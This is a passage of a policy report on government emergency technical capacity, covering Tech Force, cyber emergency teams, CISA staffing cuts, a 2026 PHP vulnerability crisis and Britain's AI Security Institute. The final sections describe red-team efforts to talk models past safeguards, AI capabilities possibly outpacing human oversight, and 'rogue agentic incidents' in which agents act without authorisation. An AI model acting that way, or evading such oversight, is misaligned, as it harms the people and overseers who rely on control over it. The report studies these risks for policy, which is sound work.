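Tech Force is useful because it puts skilled people in agencies that need them, but that does not by itself give the government a reserve of 500 technologists. A reserve needs members who have agreed to deploy, an official who can send them, and some practice at working together.

Commerce's instructions provide for none of these. The head of each bureau, such as the Census Bureau, sets a fellow's work in consultation with the chief information officers. The instructions include no on-call duty like that of the weapons laboratories' emergency responders, and no procedure for sending a fellow to another department. Other departments may have written different rules for Tech Force, but under OPM's design every agency hires, pays and manages its own fellows.

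Tech Force was deliberately designed to work differently from the Digital Service. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* quotes Kupor saying that the Digital Service gets brought in "on a project-by-project basis", while Tech Force members "will be full-time employees assigned to agencies". This helps modernisation, because a fellow who stays two years can learn an agency's systems properly and finish what they start. The drawback in an emergency is that every fellow has a manager with a reason to refuse to release them.

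The programme is also splitting up by department. NASA has its own version, and OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* announced one for the military in the summer of 2026, whose engineers will work inside military units. Kupor said in November that more departments would follow. Each version will probably suit its own department better but be harder for others to borrow people from.

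Agencies can lend employees to each other, as GSA did with the Digital Corps, so the government may not need a new law to move Tech Force fellows in an emergency. It would still have to find fellows with the right skills, get their managers to agree, and arrange access to another agency's systems. These steps could easily take longer than the fellows' travel if the government first attempted them during a crisis.

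But the people who repaired HealthCare.gov were not a reserve either. They had no contract, no duty to come and no prior exercises, yet the site worked for most users within about six weeks. The rescue began with only a handful of engineers, fewer than the 25 who would be available if only 5% of Tech Force's 500 members could go. On this view, a government needs good people within reach and a president who cares enough to call them, and standing arrangements would add expense with little benefit.

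I think this is a serious argument, but it would be stronger if the rescue had faced a tighter deadline. Enrolment stayed open for six months, so the site could work badly for two of them and still sign up millions of people. A flood, or an attack spreading through computer networks, may do most of its damage before anyone has finished phoning experts.

The engineers' experience also matched the job closely. Dickerson was doing for the government roughly what he had done at Google. In FEMA's response to Hurricane Helene, by contrast, employees reassigned from other work left a large backlog. Tech Force recruits mostly people at the start of their careers. Its managers from industry come closest to the 2013 team in experience, but they are few and have the conflicts described above.

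The HealthCare.gov rescue is a single, famous success. Improvised rescues that failed or never came together would have left much less of a record, so it is hard to say how often improvisation works. The people who had just carried out the HealthCare.gov rescue did not want to rely on improvisation again, and Dickerson went on to run a permanent unit.

Tech Force could still provide a modest reserve at little cost. To keep good people in government careers, LawAI recommends giving fellows who complete their terms "non-competitive eligibility", the right to take a federal job without competing against the public, for up to three years. The same status would let agencies quickly rehire former fellows, who would already know federal systems and in some cases still hold a clearance. The first fellows started in May 2026, so they will begin leaving in the spring of 2028 unless they extend their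 appointments.

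## Cyber emergency teams and cyber reserves

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It kept reinfecting the same machines until they slowed to a halt. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, a tenth of the network, but that figure began as a guess at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers at several universities analyzed the program and worked out fixes within about a day. Many administrators didn't receive the fixes because they had disconnected their machines from the network to protect them.

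The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, responded by paying for the first computer emergency response team (CERT), which opened within weeks at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. A small standing staff ran a hotline and could call on a roster of more than 100 outside specialists, who worked their normal jobs between call-ups.

Most governments now have such a team, and the basic work has four parts:

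1. **Receive reports.** Someone finds a flaw or an attack and tells the team.
2. **Confirm the flaw.** The team or a trusted partner reproduces the problem and works out which versions of the software have it.
3. **Coordinate the fix.** The team puts the finder in touch with the software's developers and helps them agree on a release date. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret, an arrangement called an embargo.
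4. **Warn users.** The team tells people what to install and what to do if they can't install it.

The developers of the faulty software normally write the fix, rather than the emergency team. Most of the team's work is remote, so travel causes little delay. Responders lose more time finding out which computers run the software and who is responsible for them.

### Estonia's volunteers

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. For about three weeks afterwards, floods of junk traffic hit the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers. Estonia's cyber emergency team was new and very small. It coped partly because its staff personally knew specialists at banks and internet providers, who helped filter the traffic.

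The government later made this kind of help permanent through the Cyber Defence Unit, formally established in 2011. The unit belongs to the Estonian Defence League, a volunteer military organisation. Most of its members are computer specialists with civilian jobs, and some are lawyers or other professionals. The unit's head answers to the commander of the Defence League, which is part of the national defence system under the Ministry of Defence. Civilian agencies can also ask the League for help with a cyber incident.

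The unit is a call-up reserve whose members train together, which the helpers of 2007 had not done in any organised way. Its public record consists mostly of training, exercises and preventive work, such as helping to protect online elections. As far as is publicly known, it has not had to handle another national emergency like that of 2007, so there is little evidence that it would perform well in one.

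Members of a cyber reserve face the same conflict as the nurses on American disaster medical teams, since a bank's network engineer will be busy at the bank if attackers hit the whole country. The conflict is less severe in one respect, because an engineer who works out how to block an attack can send the same instructions to every bank and ministry, while a nurse can treat only one patient at a time. Cleaning up computers that attackers have already entered is more like nursing, because someone has to work on each one.

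### The EU's prepaid responders

The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, through which the EU buys incident response services in advance from private firms it has vetted. The EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) runs the reserve with €36 million over three years, or about €440,000 a year for each of the 27 member states.

Only certain public bodies can request help from the Reserve: member states' cyber crisis authorities and emergency teams, CERT-EU on behalf of the EU's own institutions, and some non-EU countries whose agreements with the EU provide for it. The incident must be significant or large-scale, and the help goes to organisations in important sectors such as energy and health, which cannot request it themselves. If the prepaid hours are not needed for incidents in a given year, governments can use them for preparation,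 such as testing a hospital's defences. This makes good use of the money and gives the firms some work between incidents.

The Act allows up to 48 hours to answer a request from a member state. That is fast enough for cleanup after an intrusion, which can take weeks, but too slow for the first day of a fast-moving emergency. The firms also have other customers, who will call them at the same time in a widespread attack. Contracts can require firms to put the EU first, but they don't increase the number of responders. ENISA had already bought similar services for member states under an earlier support programme. News coverage of the PHP emergency in October 2026, the most obvious occasion for using the Reserve so far, does not mention any government requesting its help.

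### How CISA lost a third of its staff

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects the US government's civilian networks and advises the companies that run power grids, hospitals and other essential services. In 2025 this standing corps shrank faster than any other doing peacetime work of similar importance.

Roughly 1,000 people left CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in the first months of President Trump's second term (IBTimes UK, *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, 2026). About 600 of them took a buyout, and nearly all the senior officials left. The agency also dismissed probationary staff, including members of the "red teams" who simulate attacks to find weaknesses (Bhakta, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*, 2026). David Stern, the driving force behind a scheme that warned organisations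 about ransomware (software that locks up data until the victim pays), also left (Greig, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, 2026).

The first three figures below come from MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*. The last comes from Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026), which relays a message from Democratic congressman James Walkinshaw.

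| Date | CISA staff |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 3,300 |
| May 2025 | 2,540 |
| December 2025 | 2,389 |
| November 2026 | Roughly 2,200 |

The White House's budget proposal for fiscal year 2026 would have cut CISA from 3,732 posts to 2,649. By December 2025, the agency had 260 fewer people than the proposed number of posts. Because so many people left through buyouts, managers had limited control over which skills they lost. The people with the best offers elsewhere probably found it easiest to leave.

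A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, then made matters worse. Five weeks into it, in March 2026, acting director Nick Andersen told Congress that only about 40% of CISA's staff were working, because the law lets few employees work without pay. That was about 960 people, based on the December headcount. CISA kept up its most urgent functions but paused or scaled back most planning and preventive work. Andersen said six highly technical experts had resigned on a single day. The shutdown lasted 76 days. CISA's experience shows why the Energy Department wants its nuclear emergency team to keep working through shutdowns.

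### How fast it is rebuilding

Andersen announced a plan to hire about 330 people. In June he expected to make 180 tentative job offers by the end of the month, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*. The same month, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he wanted about 600 recruits and would probably need a year or more to find them, according to MeriTalk's *Mullin* (2026). The administration's 2027 budget proposal still called for eliminating nearly 900 CISA positions.

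In September, about 250 people had tentative offers and were waiting for clearance. On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in essential roles and expected over 400 more "in the coming months", according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026). It also said that CISA was no longer subject to the usual hiring limits.

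Between January and May 2025, CISA lost about 760 people, or 190 a month. If the 200 recruits all started between mid-June and late November, CISA hired about 36 people a month, roughly a fifth of the rate at which it had lost them. At that pace, hiring the next 400 would take 11 months, although it may go faster now that many of them are already in the queue.

Even this comparison overstates the rebuilding, because it leaves out continuing departures. If Walkinshaw's figure of 2,200 includes the 200 recruits, nearly 400 other employees must have left since December 2025 (2,389 + 200 − 2,200). But the figure is uncertain, since other numbers from the same week imply a staff of about 2,300, and Mullin could not tell Congress how many fully onboarded employees CISA had. Without a reliable headcount, the government can't work out how many of them could respond to an emergency.

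It is harder to say how much the staff losses hurt CISA. Mullin insisted that the agency had "not missed a mission", and Walkinshaw asked why it then needed hundreds more people. Andersen has said that having the right people matters more than reaching a particular headcount, and that AI will change the skills the agency needs. He may be right, in which case replacing every lost post would be a mistake. But new recruits will take time to match the judgement of an experienced threat hunter, whatever tools they have.

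House Democrats asked GAO in August to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's services (MeriTalk, *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*, 2026). In September they introduced a bill that would require CISA to assess its workforce as military branches do (Starks, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*, 2026). The president's opponents are behind both efforts, but the evidence they are asking for would settle the argument over the cuts.

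### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, disclosed two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Security companies had found them with the help of AI models. The response tested emergency teams on several continents.

@IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), a Japanese account based on the developers' own statement, traces the trouble back to 2024, when PHP commissioned an outside security audit. While fixing the problems it raised, a developer noticed signs of the first flaw. Nobody had found a practical way to attack it, every proposed repair had drawbacks, and the developers could not agree on one. They later called the delay an organisational failure. *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (PHP Foundation, 2025)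 thanks Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that supports shared software, for commissioning what appears to be the same audit. Public money helped to uncover the flaw but was not enough to get it fixed.

In July 2026, PHP joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that uses AI to find and repair flaws in widely used software. On 11 August, a researcher at the security company Calif, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, reported that the old problem could be exploited. OpenAI independently found the same cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another way to exploit it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported one more on 18 September. PHP's developers made the repair their top priority from 11 August and planned to release it at 14:00 UTC on 22 October.

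The plan failed two days before the release. The times below are in UTC and come mainly from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), which follows the PHP Foundation's account. The entries for 17 October and 02:00 on 21 October come from Amazon, quoted in Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026).

| Time | What happened | Hours after the leak |
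|---|---|---|
| 17 October | An attacker tries the flaw on one of Amazon's decoy servers | — |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread on forums and social media | 0 |
| 19:30 | PHP gives public notice and moves the release forward by a day | 4.5 |
| About 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack | 5 |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first publicly available attack code | 11 |
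| 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, releases the fix early | Nearly 17 |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the official fix | 23 |

Someone had apparently learned of the flaws at least three days before the leak, and Amazon could not tell how, so the embargo seems to have failed in more than one place. A self-employed consultant who had posted the news on an online forum apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard's chief executive defended his early release, saying he had consulted other researchers first and made the fix available to everyone. The PHP Foundation replied that attackers could study the fix before most users could install it.

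Embargoes on vulnerabilities are more likely to leak as more people learn the secret. If each person had a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that everyone did would be 0.99^50, or about 61%, for a group of 50 and about 13% for a group of 200. The real probabilities are unknown, and people's decisions affect one another, but larger groups are still more likely to leak. Warning another government or supplier early gives it time to prepare but raises the risk that attackers will also find out early.

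### What governments did

OpenAI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's national emergency team, in the week before disclosure, according to LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue*. The government then told its agencies to find the systems that used PHP and prepare to update them. Anews' *UK government reports disruption to 32 services amid cybersecurity issue* (2026) reports that the NCSC issued a public warning on 21 October and had sent 50,000 notifications to businesses and other organisations by the next day. On 22 October, 32 government services were offline and four more were partly unavailable, mostly as a precaution. The technology minister knew of no successful attack in Britain.

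OpenAI also contacted CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's new AI office, the Super Intelligence Force, but it has not said when. CISA warned the public on 21 October, the day of the fix and about a day after the leak. CERT-EU, the emergency team for the EU's institutions, issued its advisory the same day. The agencies gave much the same advice, which was to install the fix at once or disconnect the affected systems until it was installed.

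Five days later, on 26 October, CISA added the flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to be using. It gave federal agencies until 29 October to repair their systems and check them for signs of a break-in, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. Agencies had three days from the order, but eight from the release of the fix. Amazon had described broad exploitation by 22 October, so CISA could perhaps have acted sooner. But the security company CrowdStrike had still seen no successful attack as of 23 October, and CISA may have been waiting for better evidence.

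CISA issued a prompt warning despite its staffing cuts, but a handful of people can write one. The loss of a thousand staff would matter more in the next stage, when agencies need help finding PHP inside products they bought. Nobody has published a measurement of how well CISA provided that help.

Several other governments took sites offline:

- **The Netherlands** shut down DigiD and MijnOverheid, which citizens use to reach public services. The country's cyber security centre also took its own public sites down.
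- **Germany's** federal IT provider disconnected several websites, and **France's** interior ministry did the same with those of its local offices.
- **Belgium's** foreign ministry went offline after reports of attacks, which it had not confirmed.
- **Finland and Norway** also lost some government sites for a time.
- **Japan's** health ministry suspended a site with contact details for care providers.
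- **Australia's** cyber agency took down cyber.gov.au, the site that carried its own advice on the emergency.

Most of these come from TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live* (2026) and a Turkish report, TRT Haber's *PHP'deki güvenlik açığı nedeniyle dünya çapında çok sayıda site kapatıldı*. The Australian case suggests that, as a cheap precaution, an emergency team should be able to publish its advice on a separate system that shares no software with its main site. In 1988, administrators who had disconnected from the network similarly missed the repairs sent over it.

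### Was the response worth it?

The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and then millions. But three weeks later, there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. They mainly involved firewalls whose owners had left the administration pages open to the internet. Some of the experts ITPro interviewed thought the threat had been overblown.

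The number may be small because governments and companies patched or disconnected their systems in time, or because the flaws were hard to use against real websites. The difficulty of using the flaws probably explains more. CrowdStrike found that an attacker had to adapt the code to each target's version and software, and researchers reported that most of the attack code in circulation did not work reliably. Many sites also stayed exposed. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) put the share of PHP installations on versions without regular support at 73%, and although PHP offered emergency fixes for some of these, most owners probably did not install them within days. An easy attack would therefore have left many more victims, though some break-ins may not have come to light yet.

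The shutdowns may still have been reasonable, because officials on 21 October knew that a working attack existed but not how widely it would work. Losing a website for a few days does little harm compared with the possible theft of citizens' records. But shutdowns and rushed repairs do harm too. In November a series of outages disrupted banking, email and other services in the United States, and Walkinshaw said many of them appeared to come from organisations hurrying to patch flaws that AI tools had found. Nobody has estimated the total harm from the October shutdowns, so we cannot compare it with the damage they prevented.

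Reviewers were more critical of what happened before the emergency. One full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors maintain PHP, according to Tom's Hardware. Since July they had published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The number of software flaws found worldwide in 2026 is on course to be about double the 2025 record, according to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026). AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to judge the reports and agree on repairs.

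A larger CISA or NCSC could have warned more people and helped more agencies, but it could not easily have shortened the ten weeks between Calif's report and the fix. To do that, governments would have needed to pay for more people who know PHP's code, or to lend experts who had worked on the project before. OpenAI has proposed a standing arrangement in which developers, AI companies, security firms and governments check flaws and prepare fixes together, and has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools. The PHP developers are changing their procedures so that disagreements over difficult repairs reach the project's leaders sooner.

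## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is responsible for judging AI models such as those that helped find the PHP flaws. The cyber teams that responded to the flaws did not have this job. AISI's scientists test frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, to learn whether they could help someone break into a network or make a weapon, and whether people can keep them under control.

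### From taskforce to institute

The government announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they met in May, a month after the announcement, so the meeting cannot be the whole origin. In June Sunak said the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models, and the institute has depended on such promises ever since.

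The first chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had just argued in the Financial Times that companies were racing too fast towards very powerful AI. By his account, the department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June. He recruited Yarin Gal, a machine learning specialist at Oxford, as research director, and set up an advisory board of computer scientists and national security officials. AI researchers probably found it easier to say yes to someone they already knew. Hogarth also had senior backing. *New National Purpose*, a plan by the Tony Blair Institute think tank for reorganising government around technology, recommended that the taskforce report directly to the prime minister.

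On 2 November 2023, at the end of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, Sunak made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth's group took four months to build the first team in a G7 government that could evaluate frontier models. The institute published its first test results, on five unnamed models, in May 2024. This was about 13 months after the taskforce was announced, even with £100 million and the prime minister's attention. A government that began building such a team during an AI emergency could expect a similar wait.

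The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for the government to test models itself. The first was that companies' own safety research had no common standard of quality. The second was that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a chemical weapon is dangerous, for example, an examiner has to know which steps are hard and which facts are still secret.

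The institute's remit has narrowed since 2023, when it covered every risk from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. Hogarth said in Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* that the focus had been on security from the start. The change probably made AISI more useful in an emergency, because it brought the scientists closer to the NCSC and the defence laboratories they would have to work with.

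### Staff, pay and money

The AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and says its structure lets it "operate like a startup". In 2025 it advertised researcher jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. Each package combined an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical talent allowance", which at the top level was larger than the salary. This let the institute raise pay without creating new civil service grades. The offers were still lower than those at AI companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that the institute has brought top technical people into government.

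There seems to be no public figure for staff turnover at AISI. Turnover matters because AISI recruits from companies that can hire its people back at higher pay. If AISI had 100 technical staff who stayed two years on average, it would have to replace 50 a year to stay the same size.

AISI's budget was about £66 million a year before the October 2026 Budget added £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the extra money is for testing new systems and developing technical standards, but does not say how many years it covers. Spread over three years, it would raise the yearly budget to about £106 million, an increase of 60%. *Budget Bytes*, by techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, lists more money for AISI among the industry requests that the government granted.

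AISI promises its staff "substantial" computing resources but has not published an amount. It has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which it recently expanded, and in May and June 2026 it announced closer cooperation with Australia's AI safety institute and with Germany. The government's February 2025 agreement with Anthropic was mainly about economic growth, and a unit other than AISI negotiated it.

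The UK government spread one of its senior AI experts thinly. In August 2025 Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) explained that she would split her time between the two roles. In normal times this gave the prime minister an adviser who knew AISI's test results, but both employers would have wanted her full time in an AI emergency. She left both posts for personal reasons at the end of September 2026, three weeks before the PHP emergency, and became AISI's part-time vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) promised a new adviser "in due course".

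### Testing models between emergencies

AISI's best-known work is testing models before their release. The company gives the scientists access to a nearly finished model, sometimes with some of its safeguards switched off. They then put it through several kinds of test:

- Automated sets of questions and tasks, which show quickly what the model knows and can do.
- Longer tasks in which the model works as an agent, using tools on an isolated computer network to break into a simulated target.
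- Attempts by specialists to talk the model past its safeguards, so that the company can repair them.
- Experiments comparing how people perform a task with and without the model's help.

The company hears about any weaknesses before the public does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The institute's staff study chemical, biological and cyber risks. They do not publish all their methods because, according to the institute's research agenda, the work is sensitive.

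Much of the testing runs on Inspect, software that the institute wrote and released for free. Users specify a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow, and a way to score the answers. In an early progress report, the institute invited universities, companies and other governments to use it. In an emergency, several countries could then run the same test on a suspect model and compare the results without first agreeing on a method.

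The institute also estimates how quickly AI systems are becoming able to complete longer cyber tasks on their own, measuring a task's length by the time a human expert would need. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI earlier estimated this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 put the doubling time at under five months. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by 2.8 in a year (2^(12/8)), while doubling every five multiplies it by 5.3. On either estimate, an emergency plan based on last year's tests would be badly out of date.

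AISI also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. When AISI finds a dangerous skill in a newly released closed model, defenders may therefore have about half a year to prepare before the same skill is available in a model that no company can withdraw.

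These findings have led to government action at least once. In April 2026, AISI judged Anthropic's Mythos model substantially more capable at cyber attacks than any other model it had tested. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) links that analysis to a ministerial warning to British companies. AISI's analysis played a role similar to the one disease surveillance plays for epidemic investigators.

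It is less certain how much of this skill would carry over to an emergency. Someone who spends all year watching agents attack simulated networks should be good at reading the logs of a real attack and reproducing what the agent did. But the institute schedules its tests around companies' release dates, the tests involve no real victims, and its scientists do not have to persuade a hospital to disconnect its systems in the middle of the night. AISI has not published a mobilisation time, and it is unclear whether its scientists' jobs include responding at short notice. On the definition used here, AISI is therefore a strong source of in-house expertise but not yet a standing corps.

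### Access by permission

AISI can neither block a release nor make a company hand over a model. Both limits became important in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Asked about the report in Parliament, Prime Minister Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

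TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in September President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them. British officials then negotiated with the White House. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models by 12 October.

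The interruption was short, but it showed that Britain could lose access even when a company was willing to cooperate. A British law compelling companies to share models might not have prevented it, because the companies would have faced contradictory demands from two governments, and the American government has far more influence over them.

Losing access for a few weeks also does more harm in AI than in most fields. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles in five months, a model released during those weeks could be noticeably more capable than any the examiners have seen. They would then have to learn how it behaves during an incident.

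### The directors' letter

On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister about a larger gap in what the institute can see. Downing Street published the four-page letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) mainly argue that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they call themselves "highly uncertain" about this.

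Their argument starts from the companies' use of AI to build new AI. The business magazine Inc. Russia lists the figures they relied on. Under human supervision, Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

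If this continued until AI systems designed their successors without people, progress that used to take years might happen much faster, and the directors thought a marked acceleration was possible in 2027. They were also worried about partial automation. Once AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any errors those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models.

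According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

The letter's most important point for AISI is that a test shortly before release comes too late to catch problems during internal use. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. They may never release some models, and AISI might never see those. Several of the 2026 incidents involved agents that companies were testing or training, so this is already a practical problem.

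The directors acknowledged that the evidence deserves some caution. Most of the figures are the companies' own measurements, and a company preparing to sell shares has a reason to make its models sound impressive. A day of agents' work is also not the same as a day of useful research. According to the letter, shortages of computing power and training data might slow progress, as might AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Still, the growth at OpenAI was roughly twelvefold in under a year, so the trend would hold even if the measurements were far off.

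The government replied on the day of publication. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and four "guardrails" for an international agreement:

1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
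4. AI is a force for good, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at a summit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the dates as 27–28 November 2027. Burnham told MPs the world could not wait that long to act. Before the G20's meeting in Miami, AISI was due to publish draft standards on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research and managing risk. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

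The standards will be voluntary, and the reply gave AISI no new legal powers. Companies can still refuse to show the institute their internal models. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails but needs the United States and China to take part. The offer to other countries also adds work for the same hundred or so scientists.

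### The National Agentic Security Unit

The October Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to "investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents", according to the trade magazine Professional Security. An agentic incident is one in which an AI agent does something harmful that nobody authorised. The unit would be the first British body whose main purpose is responding to such incidents.

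The UK government announced on 12 October that it was preparing for serious incidents involving AI agents, which it thought could unfold faster and spread more widely than existing emergency arrangements could handle. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI were helping to work out a response, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*.

The Budget announcement left most of the practical questions open:

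| Undecided | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Host body | AISI understands the models, while the NCSC already runs an emergency service for networks |
| Staffing | Borrowed AISI or NCSC experts would be unavailable for their usual work in the emergencies that need them most |
| Powers | Without a right to see a company's logs, investigators would depend on the company's cooperation |
| Start date | Serious incidents were already happening in 2026 |

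The funding is weak evidence that the unit belongs on the cyber side. The AI security items in techUK's breakdown of the Budget add up to £415 million without the unit, and Professional Security mentions the unit alongside £154 million for cyber defences. There is also a case for keeping the unit out of AISI, because the institute had an incident in one of its own tests in July 2026, and a unit inside AISI would have to investigate its colleagues if that happened again.

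£40 million is enough for a small corps. If it covers three years and each expert costs £200,000 a year including equipment and overheads (a guess), it would pay for about 65 people. Filling one seat day and night takes five or six people, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works an average of about 31 after holidays. A first team of four on constant duty would therefore need about 22 people, leaving roughly 40 for investigations, training and relief. Specialists in agents' behaviour would probably be harder to find than the money, because AISI and the companies are looking for the same people.

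Weak reporting rules could limit the unit more than its size does. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October ministers were still considering whether to add AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that ministers had set no dates and had given neither regulators new powers nor AI companies new duties. She added that any duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims. In that case the unit would usually start work after a victim had noticed the damage, though the company that ran the agent might have known for days.

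### Partner, responder or regulator

There have been several calls to give AISI more power. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and oliritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues that the models are now dangerous enough to justify keeping that promise. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, objects that AISI "only conducts research" and that its model testing is voluntary. It proposes prohibiting superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) supports the same ban and proposes AISI as the regulator to enforce it, because AISI already has the technical expertise.

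The case against making AISI a regulator rests on trust. Kyle described AISI's staff as scientists, not politicians, and its work as based on partnerships with frontier companies (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton argues that AISI is valuable because it has become the developers' trusted partner in evaluating dangerous abilities. A company may let a research partner examine an unfinished model with its safeguards off, but it would be more careful with an organisation that could fine it. If AISI became a regulator, it might receive less information, later and through lawyers.

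Both sides agree that AISI's knowledge is valuable, but they disagree mainly about whether companies would share as much if sharing were mandatory. CDC's epidemic investigators also come only by invitation, and states do invite them, which gives some support to the voluntary side. But when an AI agent causes damage, AISI may have to request access from the organisation responsible, which has much stronger reasons to delay than a state health department that did not cause the outbreak.

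The government also needs AI companies' goodwill for other reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits, which is more than the Budget added for AISI. A government that wants investment and free computing from a company will find it awkward to announce that the company's model is unsafe, though the offer does not show that anyone has softened a test result.

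The directors' letter is evidence that AISI can still raise concerns about AI companies while depending on them for access to their models. In it, AISI used information that OpenAI and Anthropic had shared to warn that safety methods across the industry might not be good enough. Publicly blaming one company for an incident would be a harder test of AISI's independence, because that company could refuse to share its next model.

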